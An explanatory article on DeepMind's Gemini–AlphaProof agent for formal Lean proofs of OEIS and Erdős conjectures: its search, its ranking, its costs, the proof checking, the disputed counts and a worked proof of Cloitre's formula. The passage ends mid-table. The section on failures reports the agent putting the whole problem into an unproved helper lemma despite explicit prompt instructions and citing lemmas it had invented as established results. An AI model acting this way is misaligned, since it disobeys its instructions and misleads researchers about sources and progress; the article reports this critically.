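The database holds proof sketches. Here is one for a theorem far easier than any open conjecture, that n³ + 5n is divisible by 6 for every natural number n:

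```lean
theorem six_dvd (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 + 5 * n := by
  have two_dvd : 2 ∣ n ^ 3 + 5 * n := by sorry
  have three_dvd : 3 ∣ n ^ 3 + 5 * n := by sorry
  omega
```

The two `have` lines state intermediate claims without proving them. The tactic `omega`, which handles simple integer arithmetic, then derives divisibility by 6 from divisibility by 2 and by 3, so only the two intermediate claims remain to be proved.

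An episode begins when a control program picks one sketch from the database to continue and two others as inspiration. It builds a prompt from the formal problem, the chosen sketch with its plan in words, and AlphaProof's results on goals from earlier attempts. To keep the attempts varied, it also adds instructions at random, such as breaking up the unsolved goals, combining earlier ideas, or trying a completely new approach.

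The rest of the prompt stays largely the same. It asks Gemini for eight to ten small changes and for steps simple enough that AlphaProof can fill them in. It also mentions that the problem may be open and asks Gemini not to be discouraged.

Gemini changes the file with a search-and-replace tool, so it can fix one line without rewriting a long proof. Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns any errors. Gemini can also send the unsolved goals to AlphaProof, which tries to prove them. An episode allows at most 90 edits and 5 AlphaProof queries.

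When Gemini stops, the agent checks that the sketch compiles and that the original statement is intact. AlphaProof then tries again to prove any goals that are still open. If it proves them all, the finished proof goes to SafeVerify, a separate checking program. Otherwise, the agent stores the sketch in the database with its remaining gaps and AlphaProof's result on each of them.

Tsoukalas and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Erdős problem 125. Gemini called AlphaProof, which proved all but one of the goals. Gemini then split the remaining goal into three simpler lemmas and called AlphaProof again, and it proved all three.

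### Small goals and the shared cache

AlphaProof looks for a proof by searching a tree of possible tactics, guided by a neural network. For each goal, it returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. The agent inserts proofs directly into the sketch and passes disproofs and failure messages to Gemini.

A disproof shows that the plan can't work as written. If the sketch above had claimed that n³ + 5n is always divisible by 4, AlphaProof could have disproved this with n = 1, where the value is 6. A failure is much less informative, since the goal may be true but too hard for AlphaProof to prove.

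AlphaProof typically gets 400 simulations per goal. A simulation is one pass down the tree to a step that the search has not yet tried. A time limit also keeps an impossible goal from delaying everything else. AlphaProof can also train on variants of a problem while trying to solve it, but this mode needs more computing power, which DeepMind preferred to use for Gemini.

The five queries allowed can cover far more than five goals. In the pseudocode that Tsoukalas and colleagues published, each query sends every unsolved goal in the sketch.

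Different episodes often produce the same goal, so the agent keeps a cache of results that all episodes share. It identifies each goal by a hash, a short code computed from the goal and the hypotheses available at that point in the proof. If AlphaProof has already proved or disproved the same goal in any earlier sketch, the agent reuses the result, and it sends only new goals to AlphaProof.

The match has to be exact. If one sketch has a gap for a proof that 2 divides n³ + 5n, and another has the same gap with the unnecessary hypothesis that n is positive, the two goals get different codes. Gemini's prompt includes an instruction to remove irrelevant hypotheses before leaving a gap. This gives AlphaProof less to process and should also produce more cache matches.

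### Ranking unfinished proofs

The database and the way the agent uses it come from AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves computer programs by repeatedly modifying the best ones so far. AlphaEvolve can score a program by a number, such as its running time, but an unfinished proof has no such number, because Lean reports only whether the proof compiles and which goals remain.

Counting the remaining goals would not work either. The sketch above has two gaps, and this one has only one:

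```lean
theorem six_dvd (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 + 5 * n := by
  have key : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 + 5 * n := by sorry
  exact key
```

But it has made no progress, because the gap is the whole theorem.

DeepMind instead uses a cheaper language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to rank the sketches seven at a time. The most important criterion in its prompt is whether the strategy could prove the full theorem and not just special cases. The second is the quality of the gaps. A sketch may leave out routine steps but not the central idea, and it should not lose points merely because AlphaProof failed to close a gap. The third is logical correctness.

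The agent combines these rankings into one rating per sketch. It assumes that each sketch has a positive strength, and that its chance of coming first in a comparison is its strength divided by the total strength of the sketches being compared. The same rule applied to the remaining sketches gives the chances for second place, and so on. For example, if three sketches have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the strongest comes first with probability 4/7. The second strongest then beats the weakest with probability 2/3, so the chance of this exact order is 8/21, or about 38 percent.

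In practice the agent knows the rankings and has to work out the strengths. Many sets of strengths could explain the same rankings, so it draws 1,000 sets at random, favouring those that explain them well, and takes each sketch's average. It then converts the average to the Elo scale, which is best known from chess:

Elo = 1200 + 400 log₁₀(strength)

A strength of 1 gives a rating of 1200, and a strength of 10 gives 1600. A sketch rated 400 points above another should therefore win 10 of 11 comparisons.

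The agent chooses the next seven sketches to compare one at a time. For each choice, it draws a plausible strength for every sketch and takes the one with the highest draw. Strong sketches come up often, and so do those whose strength is still uncertain. Tsoukalas and colleagues settled on seven to balance the extra information per call from a larger comparison against the longer prompt it requires.

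### Choosing the next sketch

If the agent always continued the highest-rated sketch, one mistaken judgement could send the whole search down a dead end. It therefore gives a bonus to sketches that it has seldom tried. It first discards all but the 64 highest-rated sketches and rescales their ratings to run from 0 to 1. It then gives each one a score:

score = q + c · √(total visits) / (v + 1)

Here q is the rescaled rating, v is the number of times the agent has picked this sketch, and the total is the number of picks across all 64 sketches. The constant c, which DeepMind set to 0.2, controls the size of the bonus. The agent continues the sketch with the highest score.

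Suppose there have been 100 visits in total. The square root is 10, so the bonus is 2/(v + 1).

| Sketch | q | Visits (v) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 20 | 2/21 = 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Second | 0.8 | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1.47 |

The agent picks the second sketch despite its lower rating. If these were the only two sketches and their ratings didn't change, it would pick the second four times in a row before returning to the first.

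The bonus is largest for a sketch with no visits. Once the total passes 100, any unvisited sketch scores higher than every visited one, even if its q is 0 and the other's is 1. The agent then tries any new sketch that stays in the top 64 long enough to be reached. The ratings mainly determine which sketches make the top 64 and which ones the agent returns to. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose both the cutoff and the value of c by seeing what worked.

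### How the search fails

Tsoukalas and colleagues read the highest-rated sketches for a random sample of the Erdős problems that the agent had failed to solve. The agent had often put the whole difficulty into one helper lemma that restated the target in a slightly different form, and left that lemma as `sorry`. The one-gap sketch above is an extreme case. The agent kept writing such sketches even when the prompt explicitly forbade them.

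For several problems, the best sketches also relied on unproved lemmas that the agent described as established results from the literature. The researchers checked these lemmas and found that the agent had made them up. Neither fault can make an incomplete proof count as a success, because the unproved lemma is still marked with `sorry`.

Both can still waste a lot of effort, since later episodes may keep working on a sketch whose missing lemma is false or as hard as the original problem. They also suggest that the ranking is not very reliable. Gemini 3.0 Flash is told in its prompt that omitting the central idea is unacceptable, yet sketches that omitted it ranked highest. The model may have had no better sketches to choose from.

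Tsoukalas and colleagues did not report a similar analysis for the 448 OEIS conjectures that their agent failed to prove.

### Comparing simpler and more complex agents

DeepMind's basic agent runs several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of which keeps revising its own sketch without exchanging information with the others. It does not use AlphaProof, a shared database or ratings. If gaps remain at the end of an episode, Gemini adds a comment to the file with lessons from that episode, and the next episode continues from there. If the file fails validation, the agent goes back to the previous version.

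After the main Erdős run, DeepMind tried the basic agent on the nine problems the full-featured agent had solved, and it solved all nine. The researchers had expected it to do worse because, when they were planning the run, similar simple loops had done poorly on competition problems. They attribute its success to improvements in language models since then and to the compiler's feedback.

AlphaProof on its own solved none of the nine, even with about 64 hours per problem on one of Google's TPU chips. The basic agent also solved none with a smaller model (Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), given 100 attempts per problem and a limit of 24 hours. Giving Gemini 3.0 Flash access to AlphaProof did not help. These problems therefore required the stronger language model, while the other parts mainly affected the cost.

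To compare costs, DeepMind made ten attempts at each problem with the full-featured agent, using ten copies of Gemini per attempt. It also made 100 single-copy attempts with the basic agent and grouped them to simulate several copies working in parallel. The full-featured agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the six problems in the main text, numbers 125 and 138, and about twice as expensive on the other four.

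DeepMind also tested agents with only one of the two additions. Adding AlphaProof to the basic agent made little difference on four of the six problems but lowered the cost on problem 125 and on the second part of problem 12. The database seems to help only when several copies of Gemini share it. With a single copy, the full-featured agent did worse than the basic agent.

The choice of problems favours the full-featured agent because it had already solved all nine. The test could not show whether the basic agent can solve problems that the full-featured agent missed.

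At Meta, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, tested another simple agent on the same six problems, also with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their agent, h1, likewise keeps editing a single file, but it has tools for searching Mathlib and for testing fragments of a proof. After each failed submission, a language model summarises what happened before the work continues. They ran it 16 times on each problem and compared the results with DeepMind's published figures:

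| Agent | Success rate on five problems | Average cost of a success | Success rate on problem 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-featured agent, one attempt | 76% | $317 | 50% |
| Basic agent, groups of three | 75% | $191 | 10% (groups of ten) |
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 | 0% |

On average over five of the six problems, h1 did better than the full-featured agent at well under half the cost. On the sixth, problem 125, all 16 h1 attempts ended because Lean kept timing out, which Moalla and colleagues attribute to their interface to Lean. Over all six, a single h1 attempt succeeded 69 percent of the time, against 72 percent for the full-featured agent.

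The table includes only the costs of successful attempts. DeepMind did not publish the costs of failed ones, so total spending can't be compared fairly. This matters most for problem 125, where nine of the ten groups of basic-agent attempts found no proof.

Evolutionary search may still be worth using on the hardest problems, but on others much of its advantage disappears when a simple agent has better tools. Prompts also made a large difference. One h1 attempt with detailed prompts, which included instructions not to give up on open problems, did better than six attempts with one-line prompts. Comparisons between teams' agents therefore partly measure how much work each team put into tools and prompts.

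Tsoukalas and colleagues published no such comparison for the OEIS conjectures. The basic agent might have proved all 44, or some of the proofs might have depended on AlphaProof or the database. Adamczewski later ran simple agents on the same statements and settled more of them, but none of these agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the design and how much from the model.

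### What the search cost

DeepMind's researchers estimated that the OEIS run cost about $10 per settled conjecture on average, and up to about $50 for the hardest few. They gave this estimate to Adamczewski in correspondence, and he reports it in a footnote, but it does not appear in their paper. The paper's figure of a few hundred dollars per problem is for the Erdős problems. An Aarhus University web page wrongly applies that figure to the OEIS conjectures too, although one of the paper's co-authors works at the university.

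Both figures appear to leave out the cost of failures. At $10 each, the 44 OEIS proofs would have cost about $440. DeepMind has not published what the failed OEIS searches cost, but at an assumed $50 for each of the 448 unproved conjectures, they would have added $22,400 and raised the cost to about $519 per proof. On the Erdős problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the few solvable ones among the 353 took a significant amount of computing.

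It is also unclear whether the $10 includes AlphaProof. In the comparison on Erdős problems, DeepMind left AlphaProof out of the agents' costs and estimated it separately at about $60 per problem. The OEIS searches may have used AlphaProof much less, but even a fraction of $60 would noticeably change an average of $10.

For the Erdős problems, DeepMind stopped the search after 3,000 episodes, or up to 270,000 edits, if it had found no proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues give no cutoff for the OEIS conjectures, so readers can't tell how long the agent worked on the ones it failed to prove. Whether the agent finds a proof also depends partly on luck. The full-featured agent solved Erdős problem 125 in only half of its repeat attempts, so a second run on the 448 remaining conjectures might well prove some of them.

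## Checking a proof and counting the conjecture as proved

DeepMind could count a conjecture among the 44 only if the proof was valid, the Lean statement matched the conjecture on the OEIS page, and nobody had already proved it. A program called SafeVerify checked the proof, but people had to check the statement and search the literature for earlier proofs.

### What SafeVerify checks

SafeVerify, an open-source checker by a developer known as GasStationManager, compares two compiled Lean files. The target file has the definitions and the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the submitted file has the agent's proof. According to its documentation, every theorem in the target must reappear in the submission with the same name and statement. Every definition must reappear with the same content, unless the target left part of it open with `sorry`. The agent can add any number of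 helper lemmas.

The illustrative file for A051293 has one definition, four test lemmas and Cloitre's conjecture. SafeVerify would treat some possible submissions like this:

| Submitted file | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete proof with 200 extra helper lemmas | Accepted |
| Complete proof, but only of the four-term formula | Rejected: the statement differs |
| Sequence defined with {0, ..., n−1} instead of {1, ..., n} | Rejected: the definition differs |
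| `sorry` left in one test lemma | Rejected: extra axiom |
| One step proved with `native_decide` | Rejected: extra axiom |

The third submission defines the same sequence, but SafeVerify still rejects it because the tool checks whether two definitions are identical, not whether they are equivalent.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and SafeVerify allows only the three standard ones. Propositional extensionality makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Quotient soundness turns related objects into equal ones, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. Choice provides an element of any type that has one. Mathlib uses all three freely. `sorry` adds another axiom that can prove any statement, so the axiom check also finds gaps in any helper lemma the proof depends on.

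The tactic `native_decide` proves a statement by running compiled code. This can be much faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but the reader then has to trust the compiler as well, and Lean records this as an extra axiom. SafeVerify requires the kernel to check these calculations too, which matters for the OEIS because some conjectures come down to checking a large number of cases.

SafeVerify also runs every declaration in both files through the kernel again, then compares the rechecked declarations. It does not recheck Mathlib or other imported files, which the user has to trust.

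Lean can run other programs while it compiles a file, so the documentation recommends compiling submissions in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. DeepMind did this. For Epoch AI's runs, Adamczewski used three containers, none with network access. The model worked in one, a clean copy of Lean compiled the proof in another, and SafeVerify ran in the third. Only the text of the proof left the model's container.

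### Comparator and the fall from 147 to 144

Comparator is a newer program that does the same job. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, originally wrote it for the AIMO series of AI mathematics competitions. The user supplies a trusted file with the statement and a second file with the supposed proof. According to the *Comparator* documentation, if the program accepts the proof, the theorem has the same statement as in the trusted file, uses only the permitted axioms, and has passed Lean's kernel.

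SafeVerify starts from already compiled files, whereas Comparator normally compiles both files itself in a sandbox. Comparator can also run a second kernel, nanoda, in which case an invalid proof would get through only if both kernels accepted it. For files with an editable true-or-false slot, like DeepMind's, the documentation calls for an additional check, by a person if necessary, of what the prover has put in the slot.

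Other projects also use Comparator for the final check. *Lean Eval*, a benchmark for formal mathematics, counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the solution. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that runs every finished proof through Comparator before returning it to the user.

Adamczewski used Comparator to recheck the submissions of one model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had settled 147 of the 492 statements according to SafeVerify. Comparator did not confirm the results for the five statements with the unusual defect mentioned earlier, which Adamczewski does not describe. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only for lack of computing resources. The total therefore fell from 147 to 144, or from 30 to 29 percent. Future versions of the benchmark will use Comparator.

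Adamczewski attributes none of these seven changes to a mistake in the model's reasoning. But the five defective statements came from DeepMind's files, and DeepMind had also relied on SafeVerify. In his paper, he neither identifies the five nor reports running Comparator on DeepMind's proofs, so it is unclear whether the defect affects any of the 44.

### The manual review

A kernel can't compare a Lean statement with an English sentence, so DeepMind had people do it. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe this step in one sentence, crediting the agent with proofs of 44 conjectures "that a manual review found to be correctly formalized and previously unproven".

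Five co-authors (Tsoukalas, Firsching, Gergely Bérczi, Arun Suggala and Adam Zsolt Wagner) chose problems and validated solutions across the whole project. The paper does not state how many people looked at each OEIS conjecture, or what rule they followed when the agent had proved only part of a contributor's conjecture, as with Cloitre's formula.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also do not report how many proofs they had before the review. According to Adamczewski's summary, a person reviewed all 44 conjectures the system resolved and found no misformalizations, which suggests that the agent settled exactly 44 statements and all of them passed. DeepMind's own sentence is consistent with that, but also with the agent settling more than 44 and the reviewers keeping 44.

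The missing count of statements the agent settled before review would help show how accurate the Lean translations were. If the agent settled 44 and the reviewers accepted them all, translation errors were probably rare among the statements it could settle. If it settled 60, the reviewers rejected 16, or more than a quarter. A breakdown of the reasons for rejection would also help, because a faulty translation and an overlooked earlier proof need different remedies.

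The agent may have settled more than 44. SeqFan readers found two faulty statements in August, and a general-purpose model had disproved each for about a dollar or less. DeepMind's agent had attempted the same two statements and could also answer `False`. Its runs on the hardest conjectures it settled cost up to about $50, so it probably disproved at least one of the two. DeepMind may have left disproofs out of its count, since Tsoukalas and colleagues write only of proofs.

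DeepMind's 44 and Epoch's 147 are different kinds of total. Epoch counted every Lean statement that a model had settled, including disproofs, without checking that the statement was formalized correctly. Ganguly and colleagues were stricter in a similar case. When their service refuted a benchmark statement that lacked a necessary condition, they counted the problem as unsolved.

### Whether the conjecture was still open

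"Previously unproven" means that DeepMind's reviewers did not find an earlier proof, because a reviewer can only support such a claim by searching and finding nothing. The strength of this evidence depends on where they looked, and Tsoukalas and colleagues do not describe the search.

Solved problems can stay on lists of open ones for years. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems went from "open" to "solved". According to Quanta Magazine (2026), some of these had been solved years earlier, and their status changed only because someone had rediscovered or verified a proof. Erdős problems attract far more readers than most comments on OEIS pages, so an old proof of an OEIS conjecture could easily go unnoticed for longer.

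An open problem can also be very close to a known result. DeepMind's agent solved two parts of Erdős problem 12, which dates from 1970. After the team shared the proofs, it emerged that a minor change to the construction in the original paper would also have answered both questions. The problem still counted as open, but it was easier than 56 years without a solution would suggest. An OEIS conjecture could likewise stay open for years even though it follows in a few lines from a published theorem, if the theorem's author never saw the OEIS page.

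### 44 proofs reported, 38 released

In August 2026, Adamczewski reported that DeepMind's public repository contained 38 OEIS proofs, not 44, although Tsoukalas and colleagues state that it contains all their Lean proofs. Adamczewski mentions the difference in a footnote, but neither he nor DeepMind's preprint explains it.

The OEIS folder apparently also holds a graph-theory proof, GraphConjecture2. Separately from the OEIS run, Tsoukalas and colleagues report a graph-theory result that the computer program Graffiti generated as a conjecture in 1996. It concerns the largest number of leaves in a spanning tree of a graph (a tree that connects all the graph's points without forming a loop). If GraphConjecture2 is the proof of that result and Adamczewski's 38 includes it, the folder held only 37 OEIS proofs and the gap is seven.

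There are several innocent explanations. One file might prove two conjectures about the same sequence, since the 492 conjectures concern only 444 sequences. DeepMind might also have held some proofs back for a later paper or failed to upload them. A more serious possibility is that the team withdrew some proofs after finding a fault in the statements. The total should then have gone down, but reports of the *Science* article in October still gave 44.

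DeepMind reported 44 proved conjectures, but Adamczewski could find only 38 files, and DeepMind has not explained the gap. The two counts are 8.9 and 7.7 percent of the 492. The difference is small compared with the possible effect of how Gemini selected the conjectures, but it limits what outsiders can confirm. They can rerun the kernel on the 38 proofs and compare each statement with its OEIS page. For the other six, they have to rely on DeepMind's report. A list matching each of the 44 conjectures to a file would resolve the discrepancy.

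### Recording the results in the OEIS

A Lean proof appears on an OEIS page only after someone proposes adding it and the editors approve. References to DeepMind's results had begun to appear on OEIS pages by August 2026. Around the same time, Michael De Vlieger began adding results from Epoch's runs, for example to A340738.

These results were hard to cite precisely at first. Adamczewski told SeqFan that only the Lean files and the short proof summaries in his paper's appendix were available when De Vlieger started. Adamczewski then put longer AI-generated prose versions online. He suggested using them for help with wording and linking to the Lean file as the authoritative version. This makes sense because Lean's kernel has checked the Lean file, while a mistake in the prose could go unnoticed.

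After the kernel accepts a proof, an editor still has to decide how to describe the result. On A051293, writing "proved" under Cloitre's comment without mentioning the five terms would overstate what DeepMind's agent had proved. A good note would give the exact statement, link to a fixed version of the Lean file and record whether a person had compared the statement with the original conjecture.

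Adamczewski wrote that Tsoukalas and colleagues should get credit for the conjectures they had resolved first, and that anyone who had settled one even earlier should get credit too. This addresses priority between teams, but not how to divide credit for a single proof among the person who made the conjecture, the people who built and ran the agent, and the model. The signatures on an OEIS page usually show only who proposed the conjecture and who added the later note, so whoever adds the note has to state in it where the proof came from.

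Adamczewski first took his results to the OEIS editors, one of whom, Sean Irvine, suggested SeqFan as a better place to discuss them. The few contributors who replied were friendly but cautious. Karttunen called the work very interesting. About an hour later, after finding the faulty disproof for A379240, he urged people to check the claims by hand before announcing that their favourite conjecture had been settled. McNeil had already been using AI and reported "good luck" combining OpenAI's Sol model with Aristotle, an AI prover that works in Lean. None of them objected to AI systems working on OEIS conjectures, but three people are a small sample.

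### The commentary in *Science* and the worry about motivation

*Science* published DeepMind's article with a commentary on 8 October 2026. According to Zhang, the commentary's verdict was that the era of AI for research-level mathematics had arrived. The agent also solved Erdős problems and open questions in optimization and algebraic geometry. These results support that verdict better than the OEIS proofs do, since most of the OEIS conjectures had probably received little attention.

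Newspapers repeated the OEIS figure with less context. *AlphaProof Nexus, la nueva IA capaz de resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026), an article in the Argentine daily La Capital, credited the system with solving 44 of "the 492 open conjectures" of the encyclopedia. A reader would conclude that the OEIS has only 492 open conjectures, but DeepMind's starting corpus alone had 2,649.

Zhang also reports that some mathematicians worry that large-scale use of AI could weaken people's motivation to explore problems and understand proofs. The DeepMind team responds that even a failed attempt by the AI can help mathematicians understand a problem and find new ideas. In the preprint, Tsoukalas and colleagues say that the mathematicians who worked with them had this experience. Because the unfinished proofs were in Lean, these mathematicians could concentrate on the remaining gaps without rechecking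 the rest.

This point about usefulness is reasonable, but it does not quite answer the worry. A mathematician can learn a lot from an AI's failed proof and still feel less inclined to start on the next problem alone. The evidence also comes from people who were using the agent on questions they already cared about. In the OEIS run, the agent worked through a list that another model had chosen. Its 448 failures could help only if someone read the unfinished proofs, and Tsoukalas and colleagues do not report that anyone did.

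By October the argument had spread beyond this one system. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes grief and anger among mathematicians, and a search for new ideas about what to do. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, admits in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he too fears for his job. But he argues that mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, not keep problems unsolved just to preserve a familiar way of working.

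On that view, the OEIS loses nothing when a machine proves one of its conjectures, as long as people can still learn why the conjecture is true. A Lean file is often a poor way to learn this. DeepMind's supplement has ordinary written proofs for only two of the 44. Several co-authors worked on the project's written proofs, helped by drafts from an AI agent. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect interpreting AI-generated results to become a larger part of mathematicians' work. They want the profession to care less about who proved something first and more about understanding and explaining it.

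## Two of the proofs, step by step

DeepMind rewrote two of the agent's 44 OEIS proofs from Lean into ordinary mathematical prose. Tsoukalas and colleagues call these versions "deformalized". One proves Cloitre's formula for A051293, the number of subsets of {1, ..., n} with an integer average. The other proves a conjecture by Peter Bala about A228143, a sequence of determinants. Both proofs use standard tools, and a reader can check small cases of most steps by hand.

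### From subsets to a simple sum

In October 2002, Cloitre conjectured that

a(n) = (2ⁿ⁺¹/n) · (1 + 1/n + 3/n² + 13/n³ + 75/n⁴ + 541/n⁵ + o(1/n⁵))

The plan of the proof is to show that a(n) is very close to a much simpler sum,

S(n) = 2/1 + 4/2 + 8/3 + ... + 2ⁿ/n,

and then to compare S(n) with Cloitre's formula.

The proof gets from a(n) to S(n) by grouping the subsets by size. There are C(n,k) subsets with k elements, and each counts towards a(n) if k divides the sum of its elements. If the sums were spread evenly over the possible remainders modulo k, exactly 1/k of these subsets would count, which suggests an estimate of C(n,k)/k. The proof must show that the total error in these estimates is small.

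It does this with a roots-of-unity filter. For k = 2, the expression (1 + (−1)ˢ)/2 equals 1 when s is even and 0 when s is odd, so adding it up over all pairs counts the pairs with an even sum s. For larger k, the filter uses the k-th roots of unity, which are the k complex numbers w with wᵏ = 1, evenly spaced on the circle of radius 1. The average of wˢ over all k roots is 1 if k divides s, and 0 otherwise. With k = 4, the roots are 1, i, −1 and −i. They add up to 0, so the average is 0 when s = 1. Their fourth powers are all 1, so the average is 1 when s = 4.

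Adding this average up over all k-element subsets gives the exact number that qualify. The root w = 1 contributes 1/k for every subset, or C(n,k)/k in total, which is the estimate above. The other roots contribute the error. For n = 4 the numbers are:

| Size k | Number of subsets | Estimate C(4,k)/k | Subsets that qualify | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
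| 3 | 4 | 1.333 | 2 | +0.667 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Total | 15 | 8.583 | 8 | −0.583 |

The estimates also add up to something simpler:

C(n,1)/1 + C(n,2)/2 + ... + C(n,n)/n = (2¹ − 1)/1 + (2² − 1)/2 + ... + (2ⁿ − 1)/n

Tsoukalas and colleagues quote this as a well-known identity. One way to prove it is to calculate how much the left side grows when n − 1 becomes n. The number of k-element subsets grows by C(n−1,k−1), and C(n−1,k−1)/k equals C(n,k)/n. Adding up C(n,k)/n over all k gives (2ⁿ − 1)/n, because a set of n elements has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets. For n = 4, the right side is 1 + 3/2 + 7/3 + 15/4, which is again 8.583.

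Splitting off the −1s gives S(n) minus the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. This number grows only about as fast as the logarithm of n, so it doesn't affect a formula whose terms are all on the order of 2ⁿ divided by a power of n.

### Bounding the error

For each root w other than 1, the error involves the sum of wˢ over all k-element subsets. This sum is the coefficient of zᵏ in the product

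(1 + zw)(1 + zw²)(1 + zw³) ··· (1 + zwⁿ).

To multiply this out, we take either 1 or zwᵐ from each factor. Taking zwᵐ corresponds to putting m in the subset, so every k-element subset with sum s contributes wˢzᵏ.

The case n = 4, k = 2 has only one such root, w = −1. The product is (1 − z)(1 + z)(1 − z)(1 + z), which equals 1 − 2z² + z⁴. The coefficient of z² is −2 because two pairs have an even sum and four have an odd sum. Dividing by k = 2 gives the error of −1 in the table.

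The absolute value of a polynomial's coefficient is never larger than the polynomial's maximum absolute value on the circle |z| = 1. On that circle each of the n factors has absolute value at most 2, which gives a bound of 2ⁿ. That bound is useless because a(n) itself is smaller than 2ⁿ.

The bound improves because the powers of w repeat. Let L be the smallest positive number with wᴸ = 1. Any L consecutive factors multiply to 1 − (−z)ᴸ, as (1 − z)(1 + z) = 1 − z² did above, and this product has size at most 2. Each group of L factors therefore contributes one factor of 2 to the bound instead of L. The n factors form ⌊n/L⌋ complete groups, with n mod L left over, so the bound becomes 2 to the power ⌊n/L⌋ + (n mod L). This exponent is at most n/2 + 1.

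The supplement justifies the last inequality by noting that L is at least 2, but the argument also requires L to be at most n. Otherwise there would be no complete group, and the exponent would be n. This condition holds because L is at most the subset size k, and k is at most n.

Each coefficient therefore has absolute value at most 2·2^(n/2). For a given k, the filter adds k − 1 such coefficients and divides by k, so the error for that k is also at most 2·2^(n/2). Since k has n possible values, the total error is at most 2n·2^(n/2).

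This bound is very poor for small n. At n = 10 it allows an error of 640, while the estimate is 234.4 and the true count is 238. But the bound grows roughly like the square root of 2ⁿ, so it soon becomes negligible compared with the count. At n = 100, it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁷, while a(100) is about 2.6 × 10²⁸.

### An exact formula on the OEIS page

There is another way to get from a(n) to S(n), which the written proof does not use. Layman's OEIS entry lists an exact formula in terms of another sequence, A063776, and its programs compute a(n) that way. To get a(n), one adds up the following quantity for every i from 1 to n:

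(1/i) · (sum of φ(d)·2^(i/d) over the odd divisors d of i) − 1

Here φ(d) is the number of integers from 1 to d that share no factor with d except 1. For i = 3, the odd divisors are 1 and 3, and the quantity is (8 + 2·2)/3 − 1 = 3. According to the OEIS page for A082550, these quantities are the terms of that sequence, and their running totals give a(n).

The divisor d = 1 contributes 2ⁱ/i, and summing these terms over i gives S(n). Every other odd divisor is at least 3, so the remaining terms contain no power of 2 larger than 2^(i/3). Therefore a(n) and S(n) differ by at most n·2^(n/3), a tighter bound than the one in the supplement.

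The page states the exact formula without proof, so a complete argument would still have to prove the formula. But much of what was needed to prove Cloitre's conjecture was already on the same page as the conjecture, which fits the view that few people had tried to prove it.

### Comparing the sum with Cloitre's formula

Let f(n) be Cloitre's formula without its error term. It can be written as f(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹P(n)/n⁶, where

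P(n) = n⁵ + n⁴ + 3n³ + 13n² + 75n + 541.

The proof compares how much S and f grow from one n to the next. S grows by exactly 2ⁿ/n. If f grows by nearly the same amount at every step, the two stay close together. Adding up the small differences in growth to bound the total difference between S and f is called telescoping.

The difference at step n is

f(n) − f(n−1) − 2ⁿ/n = 2ⁿ · A(n) / (n⁶(n−1)⁶),

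where A(n) = 2P(n)(n−1)⁶ − P(n−1)n⁶ − n⁵(n−1)⁶. Each of the three products in A(n) is a polynomial of degree 11. When they are multiplied out and combined, all the powers from n¹¹ down to n⁶ cancel, leaving

A(n) = −4683n⁵ + 13586n⁴ − 19540n³ + 15356n² − 6342n + 1082.

For large n, the difference at each step is therefore about −4683·2ⁿ/n⁷. These differences nearly double each time, so the last few make up most of their sum, which is also of order 2ⁿ/n⁷. Cloitre's error term covers any error that is small compared with 2ⁿ⁺¹/n⁶, and this sum is smaller than that by a factor of order n.

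The cancellation depends on exactly the right coefficients. If Cloitre had written 542 instead of 541, A(n) would contain an additional n⁶. The differences between steps would then be of order 2ⁿ/n⁶ and would add up to about 2ⁿ⁺¹/n⁶, which is too large.

The number 4683 also comes from A000670, the sequence that Cloitre recognised in his coefficients. It follows 541 there, so it is the coefficient of the next term, 4683/n⁶, which the formula leaves out. Because this coefficient is large, the error becomes small compared with 1/n⁵ only when n is very large. At n = 3,332, where the OEIS table ends, the error inside the bracket is still about 1.4 times 1/n⁵. The ratio of the error to 1/n⁵ goes to 0 as n grows, which is all that the conjecture requires, but nobody could have been certain of this from the table.

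The written proof has a second small gap here. Tsoukalas and colleagues show that |A(n)| is at most 100,000n⁵ and conclude that the difference at each step is at most 100,000·2ⁿ/n⁷. This does not follow from the bound on A(n) alone, because it replaces (n−1)⁶ in the denominator with the larger n⁶. Since n is at most 2(n−1) when n ≥ 2, making the constant 64 times as large repairs the step, and the size of the constant does not affect the result. The printed inequality is still true. Its tightest case is n = 2, where the constant must be at least 77,956.

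Both gaps are only in the prose version, so neither affects the theorem. The kernel accepted the Lean proof, so that proof must handle both points correctly, perhaps with a different argument.

### Where the coefficients come from

The telescoping argument confirms the numbers 1, 1, 3, 13, 75 and 541 without explaining them. The explanation below is an addition to the supplement's proof. It starts by writing S(n) backwards, from its largest term:

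S(n) = 2ⁿ/n + 2ⁿ⁻¹/(n−1) + 2ⁿ⁻²/(n−2) + ...

The term m places from the end is 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ/(n−m). Taking out a factor of 2ⁿ/n leaves 1/2ᵐ times 1/(1 − m/n), and the geometric series turns the second of these into

1 + m/n + m²/n² + m³/n³ + ...

So the coefficient of 1/nᵏ is the sum of mᵏ/2ᵐ over m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with 0⁰ counted as 1. These sums are all whole numbers:

| k | Sum of mᵏ/2ᵐ | Half of it |
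|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
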